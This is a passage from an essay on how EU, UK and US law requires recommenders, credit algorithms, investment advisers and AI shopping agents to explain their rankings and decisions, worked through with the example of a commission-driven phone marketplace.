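Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example to predict their tastes. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked an EU court to annul the decision that classified its shop as a very large platform, or at least to free it from duties such as offering a recommender without profiling. The court dismissed the case in November 2025.

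Article 38 restricts the data that a ranking can use but not its objective. The marketplace could comply by ranking phones by their average click rate among all customers multiplied by their commission, and phone A might well stay first. But the ranking by fit uses a particular buyer's priorities, so it may count as profiling if the marketplace stores her answers under her name. A buyer who turned profiling off to escape commercial pressure could end up with a worse recommendation.

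The option also has to be easy to keep. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling, and to make the apps remember that choice. Meta appealed the ruling.

### Bans on manipulation

Article 25 of the DSA bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't apply to practices already covered by the GDPR or the directive on unfair commercial practices, so consumer law governs most of the tricks a marketplace might use to sell phones. The Commission relied on Article 25 in its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, partly because X sold a blue check mark that users could mistake for proof of identity.

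In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive by design. The case is based on the Digital Services Act's rules about risks to society, so it concerns the system's effects on people, regardless of how TikTok describes it.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, the Act's original bans, including this one, have applied since February 2025 and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The amendments added two bans, both concerning sexual imagery.

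A short battery life is hardly significant harm, so recommending phone A probably doesn't violate Article 5. A chatbot that encourages a gambler to keep gambling comes much closer to violating it. Neither ban requires a company to show anyone its reasons. A company can therefore lawfully keep a ranking that Klenk would call manipulative, as long as the ranking doesn't deceive people or distort their choices in the ways these laws forbid.

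### Explaining an individual decision

The right to an explanation is stronger when software refuses someone something important. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a woman who applied for a phone contract, and an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. When she asked why, the company that had rated her refused to explain, partly to protect its trade secrets.

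In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she had a right under the GDPR to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the credit-scoring company had actually used. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

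The GDPR right covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output. It applies to fields such as credit scoring, recruitment, education and life insurance, and gives those affected a right to learn what role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must affect them seriously, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

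These rules don't help someone who gets a poor phone recommendation, and they leave out much clinical advice. The list of fields includes emergency triage, but software that helps a doctor diagnose a patient is usually regulated as a medical device, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that Article 86 still takes effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems in these fields now take effect on 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market by that date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that keeps an old credit model without significantly changing its design could therefore avoid Article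 86 for years.

### Advice that has to fit the client

MiFID II comes much closer to requiring systems to show users their reasons. Before a private client buys an investment, the adviser must provide a written statement of how the advice meets that client's preferences, objectives and other characteristics. More detailed rules require the statement to cover how long the client wants to invest, what they know about investing, and how much risk they want and can afford. These rules also apply to automated advisers. A separate duty requires the advice to be suitable.

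The phone marketplace could give buyers a similar statement. A bad one would read, "Based on your answers, we consider phone A suitable for your needs and priorities." In a good one, the marketplace would tell the buyer that she put battery life first, that B has the best battery of the three, and that C costs less.

A suitability statement can still leave out why a product was selected. Suppose a phone counts as suitable if its fit is at least 5. All three phones pass, since even A scores 5.3, so the marketplace can recommend A to earn its €60 while accurately describing how A's camera meets one of the buyer's wishes. MiFID II has separate rules on conflicts of interest and commissions to limit this. For advice on products such as personal pensions, UK rules also require the adviser's report to explain any possible disadvantages for the client.

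Some evidence suggests that the statements are inadequate. In 2021, after national supervisors had examined firms across the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority reported that firms mostly followed the older rules on suitability, but it listed the written statements among the weak points. Supervisors read files, so this evidence does not show what clients understood.

A firm can test its own statements for boilerplate by removing the names from ten of them, deleting any sentence that merely repeats a client's answers, and asking a colleague to match the statements to the ten clients. If the colleague does little better than guessing, which produces one correct match on average, the statements are too generic to distinguish one client from another.

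### The closest American and British rules

Federal rules on equal credit opportunity require American lenders to give specific reasons when they deny someone credit. Under the official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. This is about as close as any law comes to requiring a faithful explanation. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without telling applicants whether they have lived at their address for too short a time.

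The US regulates recommendations mainly through its general ban on deception. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, claimed that its ratings were objective. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company sold higher positions to lenders, and LendEDU paid $350,000 to settle the case in 2020. In New York, a shop that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set that customer's price must disclose this, but it need not say whether the price is higher or lower as a result.

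In 2019, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority persuaded several hotel booking sites to tell people when the commission a hotel pays affects its place in the results. This is a selection reason, probably a more useful one than most platforms give under Article 27.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from platforms to every trader with an online interface. That would include a shop that sells only its own phones. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives examples of manipulative interfaces, including fake claims that a product is running out and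 pre-ticked boxes.

The proposal also forbids traders from omitting information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The marketplace might therefore have to mention A's poor battery, although it can argue that it has omitted nothing if the figure is somewhere on the product page.

For assistants that buy things, the most important clause is Article 26(4)(b), which William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) analyses. If an agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase, or has any other conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the user to confirm, even if the user has allowed it to buy without asking. An agent whose provider earned €60 for suggesting a particular phone would have to disclose the payment and get confirmation each time, while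 one funded by subscriptions could use the user's existing permission to buy. It is unclear whether a retailer's own assistant would always count as having a conflict of interest.

The clause makes a conflict of interest visible and inconvenient, but the buyer still isn't told about the battery. William Fry, an Irish law firm, calls the clause a duty of loyalty written as a product specification, which seems generous because a loyal agent would suggest phone B.

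The proposal is weaker in places than the Commission's impact assessment recommended. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the assessment's preferred option included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Article 12 covers only minors and sensitive data. As of early December 2026, the European Parliament and the member states still had to agree on a text. The rules would apply twelve months after the law entered into force.

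### Whether explaining changes the objective

The cases of LendEDU and the hotel sites suggest that a company required to describe its ranking can change the description instead of choosing a ranking it isn't ashamed of. Changing the description costs much less than giving up the income. LendEDU had to stop making false claims about its ratings, and the hotel sites had to mention commission but could still use it in their rankings.

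Rules on the advice itself have done more than rules on explaining it. The fiduciary duty behind the drop in US annuity sales, for example, concerned what advisers recommend. MiFID II supports the suitability statement with a similar rule, because it also forbids unsuitable advice. The statement has a modest effect of its own, too. To write a proper one, an adviser has to ask about the client's goals, so the firm has to collect the information it would need to rank products by fit.

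Explanations can also change a system's objective indirectly, by giving regulators a claim to check. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the effect of the DSA's transparency rules depends heavily on the bodies that oversee them. Those bodies need more information than the public notice gives. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require technical documentation that covers "what the system is designed to optimise for". That documentation would include the information an Article 27 notice can obscure, but the requirement doesn't extend to shops and feeds.

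Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, courts and authorities could order a company to disclose how an online practice works and how it affects consumers' behaviour, according to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If a marketplace had tested three button designs and kept the one that sold the most phones, a judge might be able to see the results. A company that expects to disclose such results has more reason to change what its system optimises for than one that only has to publish a paragraph of explanation.

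### Explanations for regulators and for users

An explanation that satisfies a regulator may be of little use to a customer. Under Article 27, the explanation appears in the terms and conditions, which few people read before they buy a phone. A buyer wants to know how the phones compare on what matters to her, rather than the objective, weights and records that an auditor wants.

Even BEUC, which campaigns for consumers, wants explanations mainly so that people can complain. It says they should include the system's purpose, the personal data it used and how it reached the outcome. These details would help someone contest a refused loan, but they would make it harder for a phone buyer to find the one fact they need about the battery. BEUC also warns that without clear guidelines the right in Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation". This is a campaigner's prediction, but the European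 supervisors' findings on suitability statements make it plausible.

British financial regulation has a better approach because it requires firms to do more than include the right items. Since 2023, the Consumer Duty has required them to communicate in ways that help customers make properly informed decisions, and to test important messages where appropriate.

If the marketplace ranked by fit, it could use the same calculation to explain its ranking to both the auditor and the buyer. It would keep the full scores, weights and commissions for the auditor and show the buyer three sentences about battery, price and camera. The auditor could then pick a hundred buyers at random, recompute their scores, and check whether the drawback each buyer saw was the largest one.
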